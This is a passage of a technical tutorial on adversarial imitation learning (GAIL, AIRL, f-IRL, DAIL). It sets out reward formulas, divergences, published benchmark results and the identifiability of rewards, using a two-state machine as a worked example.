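In 2016 Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained each expert with TRPO on the true reward. They compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with two methods that use the feature-based reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. The table gives average scores on the six harder tasks, with the smallest set of demonstrations for each. "Feature matching" is the method that uses Abbeel and Ng's class.

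| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 | −4.1 |

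GAIL reached the expert's level on three of the six tasks from very little data. Cloning only partly caught up as the data grew, scoring 5,661 with 240 demonstrations of the humanoid task. On Reacher, cloning did better than GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below the −43.2 that random actions achieve, and an entropy bonus of weight 0.001 raised its average only to −32.4. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on the other tasks.

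The set-up put cloning at a disadvantage because Ho and Ermon kept only one time step in twenty, leaving about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this subsampling makes the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. The table is therefore good evidence about very small datasets but weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

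GAIL also needed far more interaction with the environment than demonstration data. On most of the harder tasks the learner took 25 million steps in the simulator, and on the humanoid 75 million, too many for a physical robot. Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the number of steps about tenfold on average by storing old experience and repeatedly training both the policy and the discriminator on it. Their discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies, although the theory calls for the current policy. Correcting for this would require weighting each sample by a density ratio that is hard to estimate, but they found the method worked without the weights.

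### Other divergences give other rewards

Because the discriminator supplies the density ratio, a designer can replace $-\log(1-D)$ with another function of that ratio to minimise a divergence other than Jensen-Shannon. Ghasemipour and colleagues classified the known methods by the divergence each one minimises. FAIRL, the variant they built to compare with cloning, minimises the forward KL divergence. The last two columns give the reward that each formula assigns on the machine when the learner slips 20% of the time.

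| Divergence | Method | Reward | "Continue" | Slip or Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | GAIL | $-\log(1-D)=\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$ | AIRL | $\log D-\log(1-D)=\ell$ | 0.20 | −0.61 |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)$ | FAIRL | $-\ell\,e^{\ell}$ | −0.24 | 0.33 |
| No standard name | GAIL variant | $\log D=-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −0.60 | −1.05 |

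Ghasemipour and colleagues give GAIL's reward as $\log D$, whereas the derivation above leads to $-\log(1-D)$. The AIRL row applies to AIRL's reward formula with an unrestricted discriminator. AIRL as published uses a specially structured discriminator, and Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) dispute in *f-IRL* that this version minimises the reverse KL divergence.

The reverse and forward KL divergences penalise different mistakes. The reverse KL divergence averages over the learner's visits, so it heavily penalises going where the expert seldom goes but barely penalises leaving out some of what the expert does. Minimising it is called mode-seeking, because a learner that cannot copy all of the expert's behaviours settles on one of them. The forward KL divergence averages over the expert's visits, so it heavily penalises omissions, and the learner spreads out to cover every behaviour (mode-covering).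 Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the learner's policy can represent only a single steering angle with some scatter around it. A mode-seeking learner picks one side, while a mode-covering learner centres its steering between the two and often hits the obstacle.

On the machine, a learner that never slips has a reverse KL divergence of only 0.19 from the expert. Its forward KL divergence is infinite because it never does something the expert does. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, is 0.13.

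Ghasemipour and colleagues expected mode-seeking to help imitation, especially with few demonstrations, because the learner's own trajectories need to look like the expert's. Their experiments were inconclusive. With four demonstrations, the learner scored 8,043 on HalfCheetah with AIRL's reward and 7,924 with FAIRL's, while on Ant the scores were 6,024 and 6,607. They add that either method can beat the other with enough tuning. The experts were trained policies that probably had one way of doing each task, so the test was unlikely to show an effect of mode-seeking.

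FAIRL's row in the table shows that its formula gives the wrong rewards when the learner nearly matches the expert. The learner already slips twice as often as the expert, yet the formula rewards slipping and penalises "continue", so the next policy step makes the learner slip more. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the formula by noting that its average over the learner's own pairs equals minus the forward KL divergence. But the reward depends on the policy through $\ell$, and a step of reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed. The derivative of the divergence gives a different reward, the density ratio $e^{\ell}$, which is higher for "continue" than for slipping. FAIRL's formula increases with the density ratio only up to a ratio of about 0.37. It can therefore move a learner that is far from the expert towards the expert's behaviour, which fits Ghasemipour and colleagues' description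 of it as covering that behaviour from the outside inwards. In a much larger set of experiments, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that FAIRL did much worse than the other three rewards. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues suspected that the cause was its exponential term, which can become very large, and limiting the size of the reward helped considerably.

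### The sign of the reward

The machine runs forever, so adding a constant to every reward would not change which policy is best. But many tasks can end, for example when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the learner earns no reward afterwards. An always-positive reward such as $-\log(1-D)$ then favours long episodes, and an always-negative one such as $\log D$ favours short ones, whatever the discriminator has learned.

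Suppose that reaching Stopped ended the run, and that the discriminator gave $D=1/2$ for every pair, which supplies no information. Under $-\log(1-D)$ each step earns 0.69, so a learner that never slips collects 6.9 and one that slips at once collects 0.69. Under $\log D$ the two totals are −6.9 and −0.69, so slipping at once becomes the best policy.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the positive reward favors a detour over the expert's behavior. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the best discriminator for these two trajectories, the reward is 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. At a discount of 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's detour. The detour has the higher return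 at any discount above about 0.73, which is far below the values in common use.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In many walking tasks an episode ends when the robot falls, so the robot can learn to stay upright from any reward that is always positive. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to attribute the robot's success to the learned reward. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end episodes early to avoid them.

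They fix this by also learning a reward for the end of the episode. They add an absorbing state, which the learner enters when an episode finishes and never leaves, and mark it with an extra input so that the discriminator can score it like any other state. The absorbing state earns a high reward if the expert's episodes end early, because it is then frequent in the expert's data, and a low reward if they run long. With $D=1/2$ everywhere, including the absorbing state, both learners in the example above would collect 6.9. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on tasks with episodes of varying length. Without the absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, but adding the state removed this advantage.

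### Instability and its remedies

Adversarial training is often unstable because each model's target moves as the other learns. A discriminator that separates expert data from the policy's almost perfectly gives nearly the same low reward to everything the policy does, so the reward doesn't show which changes help. It may also have memorised the demonstrations. An under-trained discriminator gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to language models, counters these problems with several discriminator steps for each policy step, a store of past samples and a limit on the size of the reward.

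GAIL's formula has its own weakness because a small change in an overconfident discriminator's output can double the reward, from 4.6 at $D=0.99$ to 9.2 at $D=0.9999$. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a fix called CREDO, which caps the reward. Orsini and colleagues had earlier tried such caps and found only small gains for this reward, so overconfidence may matter less in practice than the formula suggests.

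In the broadest test of such details, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices at once, with 11 demonstrations for each task. Rescaling the observations to a common range often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed no explicit regularisation. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, worked best, but dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were only slightly worse. Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

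Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn considerably faster if it started from a cloned policy, but Orsini and colleagues found that the overall gain was very small. They found that the cloned policy usually deteriorated within a short time because the discriminator and the value estimates were still randomly initialized.

AIRL's reward formula worked best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and GAIL's worked best when they came from people. The human demonstrators could stop when they judged the task finished, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence helps here because no single mismatch can dominate it. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the result is a reason to test on human data rather than a general rule for choosing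 a reward. They also ranked every setting by the true reward, which people who need imitation learning don't usually have.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared automatically tuned methods and recommended considering non-adversarial ones first.

### A reward formula found by search

Every formula in the table of divergences came from theory. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better one by trial. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of existing formulas into new ones, written as code. For each candidate they trained a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, then measured the Wasserstein distance, which is based on moving probability, between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. The best candidates became the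 parents of the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

$$r=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big],\qquad \sigma(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and rises in an S-shaped curve. Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method DAIL. On the game used for the search, DAIL ended with a Wasserstein distance 20% lower than GAIL's and a return 12.5% higher. It also did better than the older formulas on the other simplified games. On a set of simulated robots, it had the best average, though AIRL's median was slightly higher.

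Their explanation concerns how each method rewards poor behaviour. During training, most of the learner's pairs had a log-ratio $\ell$ between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, where the policy was acting almost at random. At $\ell=-2$, GAIL's reward is still 0.127, about a fifth of its value at a perfect match, while DAIL's is 0.002, under a hundredth of its value at a perfect match. Similarly, on the machine, GAIL's reward for a slip is 54% of its reward for "continue", compared with 24% for DAIL.

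DAIL's gain over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Across five regularisation settings, DAIL beat GAIL in three, most clearly with spectral normalisation (0.80 against 0.32 of the expert's return), and lost in two, one of which used no regularisation (0.80 against 0.85). DAIL's formula is always positive, so it shares GAIL's preference for long episodes. The games had episodes of varying length, and Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of AIRL's reward there to its mostly negative values. Some of DAIL's lead over AIRL on the games may therefore come from the sign of its reward, but this cannot explain its lead over GAIL, whose reward is also positive. DAIL's formula corresponds to no valid divergence of the kind in the table, so there is no proof that training will converge.

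### What remains after a perfect match

If training succeeds completely, $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$ and the optimal discriminator is $1/2$ for every pair that the expert visits. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this equilibrium as the point where the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two policies. GAIL's reward is then $\log 2$ for all these pairs. On the machine, "continue", slips and steps in Stopped all earn 0.69, so every policy, from never slipping to always slipping, has the same return, and the learned reward contains no information about the true one. For pairs that neither policy visits, the formula for $D^*$ gives zero divided by zero, so the discriminator's output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

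An entropy bonus keeps the match slightly imperfect, which preserves a little information. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value Ho and Ermon tried on Reacher, the machine's reward for "continue" would be about 0.001 above the other two. A discriminator trained on a few thousand samples could not reliably measure a gap that small.

GAIL's reward thus corrects the current policy. It pushes the learner to do some things more often and others less often, and it vanishes when there is nothing left to correct. Ni and colleagues likewise call this reward non-stationary and explain that it cannot train a new policy from scratch, so users discard it after training.

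Their method, f-IRL, keeps a separate reward network $r_\theta(s)$ and uses the discriminator only to update it. It matches the frequencies of states alone, so the demonstrations need not include actions. Each round has three steps. The learner trains a soft-optimal policy on the current reward, a discriminator estimates the ratio $u(s)=\rho_E(s)/\rho_\theta(s)$ between the expert's state frequencies and the policy's, and the reward parameters $\theta$ move down the gradient of the chosen divergence:

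$$\nabla_\theta D_f=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}h\big(u(s_t)\big),\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right).$$

The covariance is over the policy's trajectories of $T$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the temperature. The function $h(u)$ is $-u$ for the forward KL divergence, $1-\log u$ for the reverse KL and $-\log(1+u)$ for Jensen-Shannon. All three decrease as $u$ grows, so a step down the gradient raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. When the expert and the policy visit states equally often, $u=1$ everywhere and the first sum is the same for every trajectory. The covariance is then zero, so the updates stop, but the learned reward remains.

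On the machine at temperature 1, the state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is 2.34 lower in Stopped than in Working, which is the same penalty that the multipliers gave earlier. This reward ranks the states correctly, although the true difference is 1. To check that state-only rewards of this kind are usable, Ni and colleagues trained new policies on rewards learned from a single demonstration. The policies reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant.

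Early in training, when the policy's trajectories are far from the expert's, f-IRL's gradient gives little guidance. Ni and colleagues therefore mix expert trajectories into the covariance, which biases the gradient until the two distributions agree. f-IRL also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem within each reward update, a step GAIL had removed. AIRL keeps GAIL's alternating loop but builds the discriminator around a reward term, so that a reward can remain after the policy matches the expert.

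## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works

GAIL's discriminator learns the whole ratio between the expert's behaviour and the learner's, which contains no information once the two match. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) computes the learner's part of the ratio instead of learning it. The learner's policy is a known function, so the algorithm can put the probability it gives each action directly into the discriminator. The network then has to learn only the expert's part, which remains informative after the learner's behaviour matches the expert's.

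### Filling in the policy's probability

The idea comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, who applied it to whole trajectories. The best discriminator for trajectories is $p_E(\tau)/(p_E(\tau)+\pi(\tau))$, where $p_E(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce trajectory $\tau$. Finn and colleagues compute $\pi(\tau)$ and model only $p_E(\tau)$, using the formula from maximum-entropy IRL:

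$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)+\pi(\tau)}.$$

Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along the trajectory. In code, the discriminator is an ordinary classifier, except that it subtracts $\log\pi(\tau)$ from the network's output before converting it to a probability. The classifier learns the normaliser $Z$ as a constant offset along with its other parameters. The discriminator is optimal when $\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z=p_E(\tau)$, whatever the current policy is, and Finn and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable.

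Training this classifier also performs maximum-entropy IRL, where the difficult step was computing $Z$, a sum over every possible trajectory. An earlier method, guided cost learning, estimates $Z$ by importance sampling. It runs a policy, weights each trajectory by $\exp R_\theta(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$ to correct for how often the policy produces it, and averages the weights. Between reward updates, it trains the policy for a few steps on the current reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes the samples more like the model's trajectories and the estimate less noisy.

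Finn and colleagues showed that GAN-guided cost learning, the adversarial version of guided cost learning, reproduces all three parts of the original method. The $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the true normaliser. With that $Z$, the discriminator's gradient is the one guided cost learning uses to raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The policy's objective is the learned reward plus entropy.

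If $\pi(\tau)$ can be computed, the policy can also be trained by directly maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is behaviour cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still be better when the policy is too simple to represent all of the expert's behaviour. Maximum likelihood makes such a policy mode-covering, whereas training it on a learned reward makes it mode-seeking. This requires a reward more flexible than the policy, but a flexible reward is easier to design than a flexible policy because it does not have to generate behaviour.

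Importance weights for whole trajectories can vary widely because each is a product over many steps. Suppose the two-state machine's current policy slips 20% of the time and the model slips 10% of the time. Every "continue" multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.8, and every slip multiplies it by 0.1/0.2. The average squared weight is 1.06 after one choice in Working but 429 after 100 choices, so 1,000 sampled runs are only about as informative as two runs drawn from the model itself. Finn and colleagues mix demonstrations into the samples, which stops any weight from exceeding twice the average.

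A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories gets only one label per trajectory. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give it 50 expert examples, while a discriminator that classifies single steps gets 50,000. Whole runs are also much easier to tell apart than single state-action pairs. After 100 choices in Working, the best classifier could correctly identify 92% of the machine's runs from the number of slips, compared with 57% for single pairs.

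Finn and colleagues reported no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported the first in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. They found that the trajectory discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

### A discriminator for single transitions

AIRL classifies transitions $(s,a,s')$ instead. To see where its formula comes from, write the learned reward for one transition as $f(s,a,s')$. The probabilities of the starting state and of each change of state are the same for the expert and the learner, so they cancel from the ratio. The log-odds of the trajectory discriminator are then a sum over steps,

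$$\log\frac{D(\tau)}{1-D(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\exp f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}+\text{constant}.$$

AIRL takes one term of this sum and uses it as the log-odds for a single transition. The corresponding discriminator is

$$D=\frac{\exp f}{\exp f+\pi},$$

where $f$ stands for $f(s,a,s')$ and $\pi$ for $\pi(a\mid s)$. We can check this by dividing $D$ by $1-D=\pi/(\exp f+\pi)$, which leaves $\exp f/\pi$. Taking logs gives

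$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

AIRL gives the policy this quantity as its reward. When we average over the policy's own actions, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ becomes the entropy of its choices, so the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big].$$

This is the soft-optimal objective at temperature 1, with $f$ as the reward. The entropy bonus is therefore built into the discriminator's output.

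The $\pi$ term corrects for how often the learner already takes an action. Suppose $\exp f=0.1$ for a slip. If the learner slips half the time, $D=0.1/0.6\approx0.17$ and the reward is $-1.61$, which discourages slipping. If the learner slips 1% of the time, with the same $f$, $D\approx0.91$ and the reward is $+2.30$, which encourages slipping.

AIRL keeps GAIL's four-step loop, with a new discriminator and reward:

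1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the expert's transitions from the policy's, filling in $\pi(a\mid s)$ and adjusting only $f$.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

Fu and colleagues used TRPO for the last step, as Ho and Ermon did for GAIL. They trained the discriminator on policy samples from the current round and the previous 20. Without the old samples, the reward tends to fit only the latest policy's behaviour and can stop penalizing mistakes made by earlier policies. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward may then repeat them.

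### What the discriminator learns at the saddle point

When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs $1/2$ for every transition. That requires $\exp f=\pi$, and since $\pi$ is now the expert's policy $\pi_E$,

$$f(s,a,s')=\log\pi_E(a\mid s).$$

On the machine, $f$ is $\log0.9=-0.105$ for continuing and $\log0.1=-2.303$ for slipping. It is 0 in Stopped, where there is only one action. The policy's reward, $f-\log\pi$, is zero everywhere, so it is as uninformative as GAIL's, but unlike GAIL, AIRL still has $f$, which records the expert's preferences.

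For a soft-optimal expert, these log-probabilities are the soft advantage. Kang points out that anyone could estimate them by recording how often the expert takes each action in each state. At the saddle point, $f$ therefore contains the same information as a perfect behaviour-cloning policy.

This reward also transfers poorly to new environments. With $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ as the reward, a state value of zero everywhere solves the soft-optimal equations, because the expert's action probabilities sum to 1 in each state. The soft-optimal policy is then $\pi_E$, whatever the dynamics. Suppose someone rewires the machine so that "continue" leads to Stopped and "slip" keeps it in Working. A learner trained on $f$ would still choose "continue" 90% of the time, and its normalised return would fall from 0.917 to 0.552. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics it was learned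 in.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues build $f$ from two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The term $g$ is the reward to keep, and $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ is a shaping term, where $h$ assigns each state a number called a potential. Adding such a term to a reward is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a trajectory, each $h$ added at one step cancels at the next, so a long run's discounted total changes only by $-h(s_0)$, which no action can affect. Gleave and Toyer prove that the soft-optimal policy is unchanged for the same reason.

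This form suits the soft advantage. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft-optimal equations give

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Setting $g=r$ and $h=V$ reproduces it exactly. The $h$ term is meant to account for the part of $f$ that comes from future value, leaving the immediate reward in $g$.

The split works only if $g$ cannot represent the terms in $h$. If $g$ could also depend on the action, then for any $h$ we could set $g(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\gamma h(s')+h(s)$ and obtain the same $f$, so training the discriminator would not favor one split over another. With $h=0$, for example, $g$ would be the expert's log-probabilities, which have the transfer problem described above.

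A $g$ that depends only on the state has the same value for both actions in Working. On the machine, the difference of 2.197 between continuing and slipping must therefore come from $h$, through the states that the two actions lead to. The discount multiplies the difference in the potential $h$ between these states by 0.9, so $h$ is $2.197/0.9=2.441$ higher in Working than in Stopped. The remaining equations make $g$ 2.34 higher in Working than in Stopped, the same gap as in f-IRL's state-only reward. In the rewired machine, a learner trained on $g$ would choose "slip" 90% of the time and keep its normalised return of 0.917.

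Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant under strict conditions, including a deterministic environment and a true reward that depends only on the state.

### The weak step in the derivation

The one-step terms sum to the correct log-odds for a trajectory, but a single term is not the correct log-odds for its transition. Kang explains that a true classifier for single transitions would have to account for every time and every history that could produce the transition. AIRL's discriminator is a local surrogate for the trajectory discriminator, and its formula has no separate term for how often the learner visits each state.

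During training, $f$ has to make up for the missing term. The density-ratio identity gives the log-odds of the best possible discriminator for state-action pairs as $\log(\rho_E(s,a)/\rho_\pi(s,a))$. Setting this equal to $f-\log\pi$ gives

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)},$$

where $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\pi(s)$ are the discounted frequencies of the state. The second term depends on the current policy and disappears only when the learner visits states as often as the expert does. Ni and colleagues use this dependence to argue that $f$ cannot be both a fixed reward and an accurate density ratio throughout training. This dependence is also why they dispute that AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence.

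The table shows the best $f$ for three learners on the machine, and the gap in $g$ that follows from it.

| Learner's slip rate | $f$, continue | $f$, slip | $f$, Stopped | $g$ in Working minus $g$ in Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.026 | −2.223 | −0.614 | 3.03 |
| 10% (matches the expert) | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 5.8% | −0.140 | −2.338 | 0.503 | 1.80 |

A reward taken from the first row would penalise Stopped too heavily. Its soft-optimal policy slips only 5.8% of the time, which leads to the third row, where the penalty is too small. If each round trained the discriminator perfectly and then found the soft-optimal policy for $f$, the slip rate would go from 20% to 5.8%, 14.7%, 7.5% and 12.4%, gradually approaching 10%. The errors shrink here, but the example has exact frequencies and only two states.

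The claim that AIRL maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations has the same weakness. Fu and colleagues derive a discriminator gradient with the same form as the likelihood gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. The likelihood gradient uses the state-action frequencies of the soft-optimal policy for $f$. The discriminator gradient replaces these with $\exp f$ multiplied by the current policy's state frequencies, which can be very different.

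Suppose $f$ starts at zero everywhere and the learner slips 20% of the time. The likelihood gradient strongly raises $f$ for "continue", because the expert's frequency of 0.826 is well above the 0.451 of the soft-optimal policy for $f=0$. The discriminator's gradient slightly lowers $f$ for "continue", because $\exp f$ starts at 1 for both actions in Working. These values sum to 2, but the probabilities of the two actions must sum to 1, so the discriminator has to lower both.

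Gleave and Toyer give a condition under which the discriminator's gradient points in the same direction as the likelihood gradient. Suppose $f$ is already the soft advantage for some reward, and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. Then $\exp f=\pi$, so $D=1/2$ on every transition, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. A training step would therefore improve the likelihood. They add that nothing guarantees that $f$ is ever a soft advantage during training, so the result helps explain why AIRL often works but does not prove that it converges. The result also assumes deterministic transitions and no discounting, although people routinely use AIRL with a discount.

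Ni and colleagues conclude that AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL agree only at the global optimum, when the policy already matches the expert. This condition is stricter than necessary, because they require each importance weight to be exactly right. Gleave and Toyer's calculation needs the policy to be optimal for $f$, even if $f$ does not yet explain the expert's behavior. Under either condition, AIRL has the right saddle point, but it does not generally follow the likelihood gradient before reaching it.

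### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested whether AIRL could recover a known reward, using small, randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action in one state earned a reward of 1, and all other actions earned 0. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. With a $g$ that could depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained a policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the other did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Their proof assumes deterministic transitions, but these problems had randomly drawn transition matrices, so the result suggests that the method can also work outside the proof's conditions.

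In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left, but in the new maze it had to go round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the point to follow its old path, which was now blocked. GAN-guided cost learning scored about −40 with either kind of reward, and a policy trained with GAIL and moved unchanged into the new maze scored −29.9.

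The hardest test changed the learner's body. The demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the test ant had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | −58.8 |
| GAN-guided cost learning, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-guided cost learning, state-only reward | −43.4 |
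| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The disabled ant trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait it could not have copied from the healthy ant, which ran sideways. Its score was 41% of what training on the true reward achieved, so the learned reward was useful but far from equivalent to the true one.

The 189-point gap between AIRL and GAIL is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GAIL policy was never trained with the new body, while AIRL's learner trained with it from the start. GAN-guided cost learning was also trained with the new body, but Fu and colleagues say it had performed poorly even on the original task. The best evidence for the state-only design is therefore the comparison with AIRL's own state-action reward, which failed in the maze and on the random problems. For the robot and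 maze tasks, Fu and colleagues also restricted $g$ to a linear function of its inputs, while $h$ was a neural network. This may have helped to keep shaping out of $g$, so the results do not isolate the effect of making $g$ state-only.

Ni and colleagues later ran AIRL on the disabled ant using the original environment code, but could not match the published score. This suggests that AIRL's performance depends heavily on training details. It does not show that the published result was wrong, because Ni and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and the original paper does not report how many demonstrations it used for this task.

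### The original imitation experiments

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on four ordinary imitation tasks, in which the environment did not change. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Task | GAN-guided cost learning | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
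| Ant | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| HalfCheetah | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL performed about equally, with AIRL ahead on two tasks and GAIL on the other two. These results show no loss of performance from learning a reward, which Ho and Ermon had argued is an indirect way to imitate. However, the comparison used a generous fifty demonstrations, and it does not show how the methods would rank with the four that Ho and Ermon used for most of their harder tasks. GAN-guided cost learning came close to the other methods only on the pendulum. On the swimmer, it was barely better than random actions, which scored −11.5.

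The state-only version scored lower than the unrestricted one on all four tasks. The difference was small on the swimmer, but on HalfCheetah the score fell by about half. One possible reason is that a state-only $g$ cannot represent a reward term that depends directly on the action, such as a penalty for effort. Fu and colleagues therefore used a state-only reward when they wanted it to transfer, and an unrestricted one when they only wanted to imitate.

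## What can be known about the true reward

More than one reward fits the demonstrations from the two-state machine. A penalty of 2.34 for each step in Stopped makes a soft-optimal learner slip 10% of the time, and so does a penalty of 2.10 for each slip. More demonstrations cannot show which is right, because both rewards predict the same demonstrations. The difference matters once someone changes the machine. To choose between them, an observer needs an extra assumption, such as AIRL's state-only reward, or a different kind of data.

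### Which rewards explain the same behaviour

Reward shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward for some potential $\Phi$. This leaves the optimal and soft-optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the transition probabilities are unknown.

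If the expert is soft-optimal, shaping is also the only ambiguity. Fix the transition probabilities, the discount and a temperature of 1. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ then have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

$$r_2(s,a)-r_1(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]-\Phi(s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this for their own models of choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for experts with an entropy bonus. The proof starts by rearranging the soft-optimal equations:

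$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

If two rewards share a policy, subtracting one equation from the other cancels $\log\pi$ and leaves only a difference in state values, which has the form of shaping. Conversely, Cao and colleagues show that any function of the state can replace $V$. The resulting reward has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and the chosen function as its value, so the values cannot be inferred from the policy.

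Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions has 64 unknown rewards. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 48 numbers, which leaves 16 unknowns, one for each state. The machine has three state-action pairs and one free probability, so two unknowns remain. One is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change the policy on a machine that runs forever. The other is how to divide the penalty between slipping and being in Stopped.

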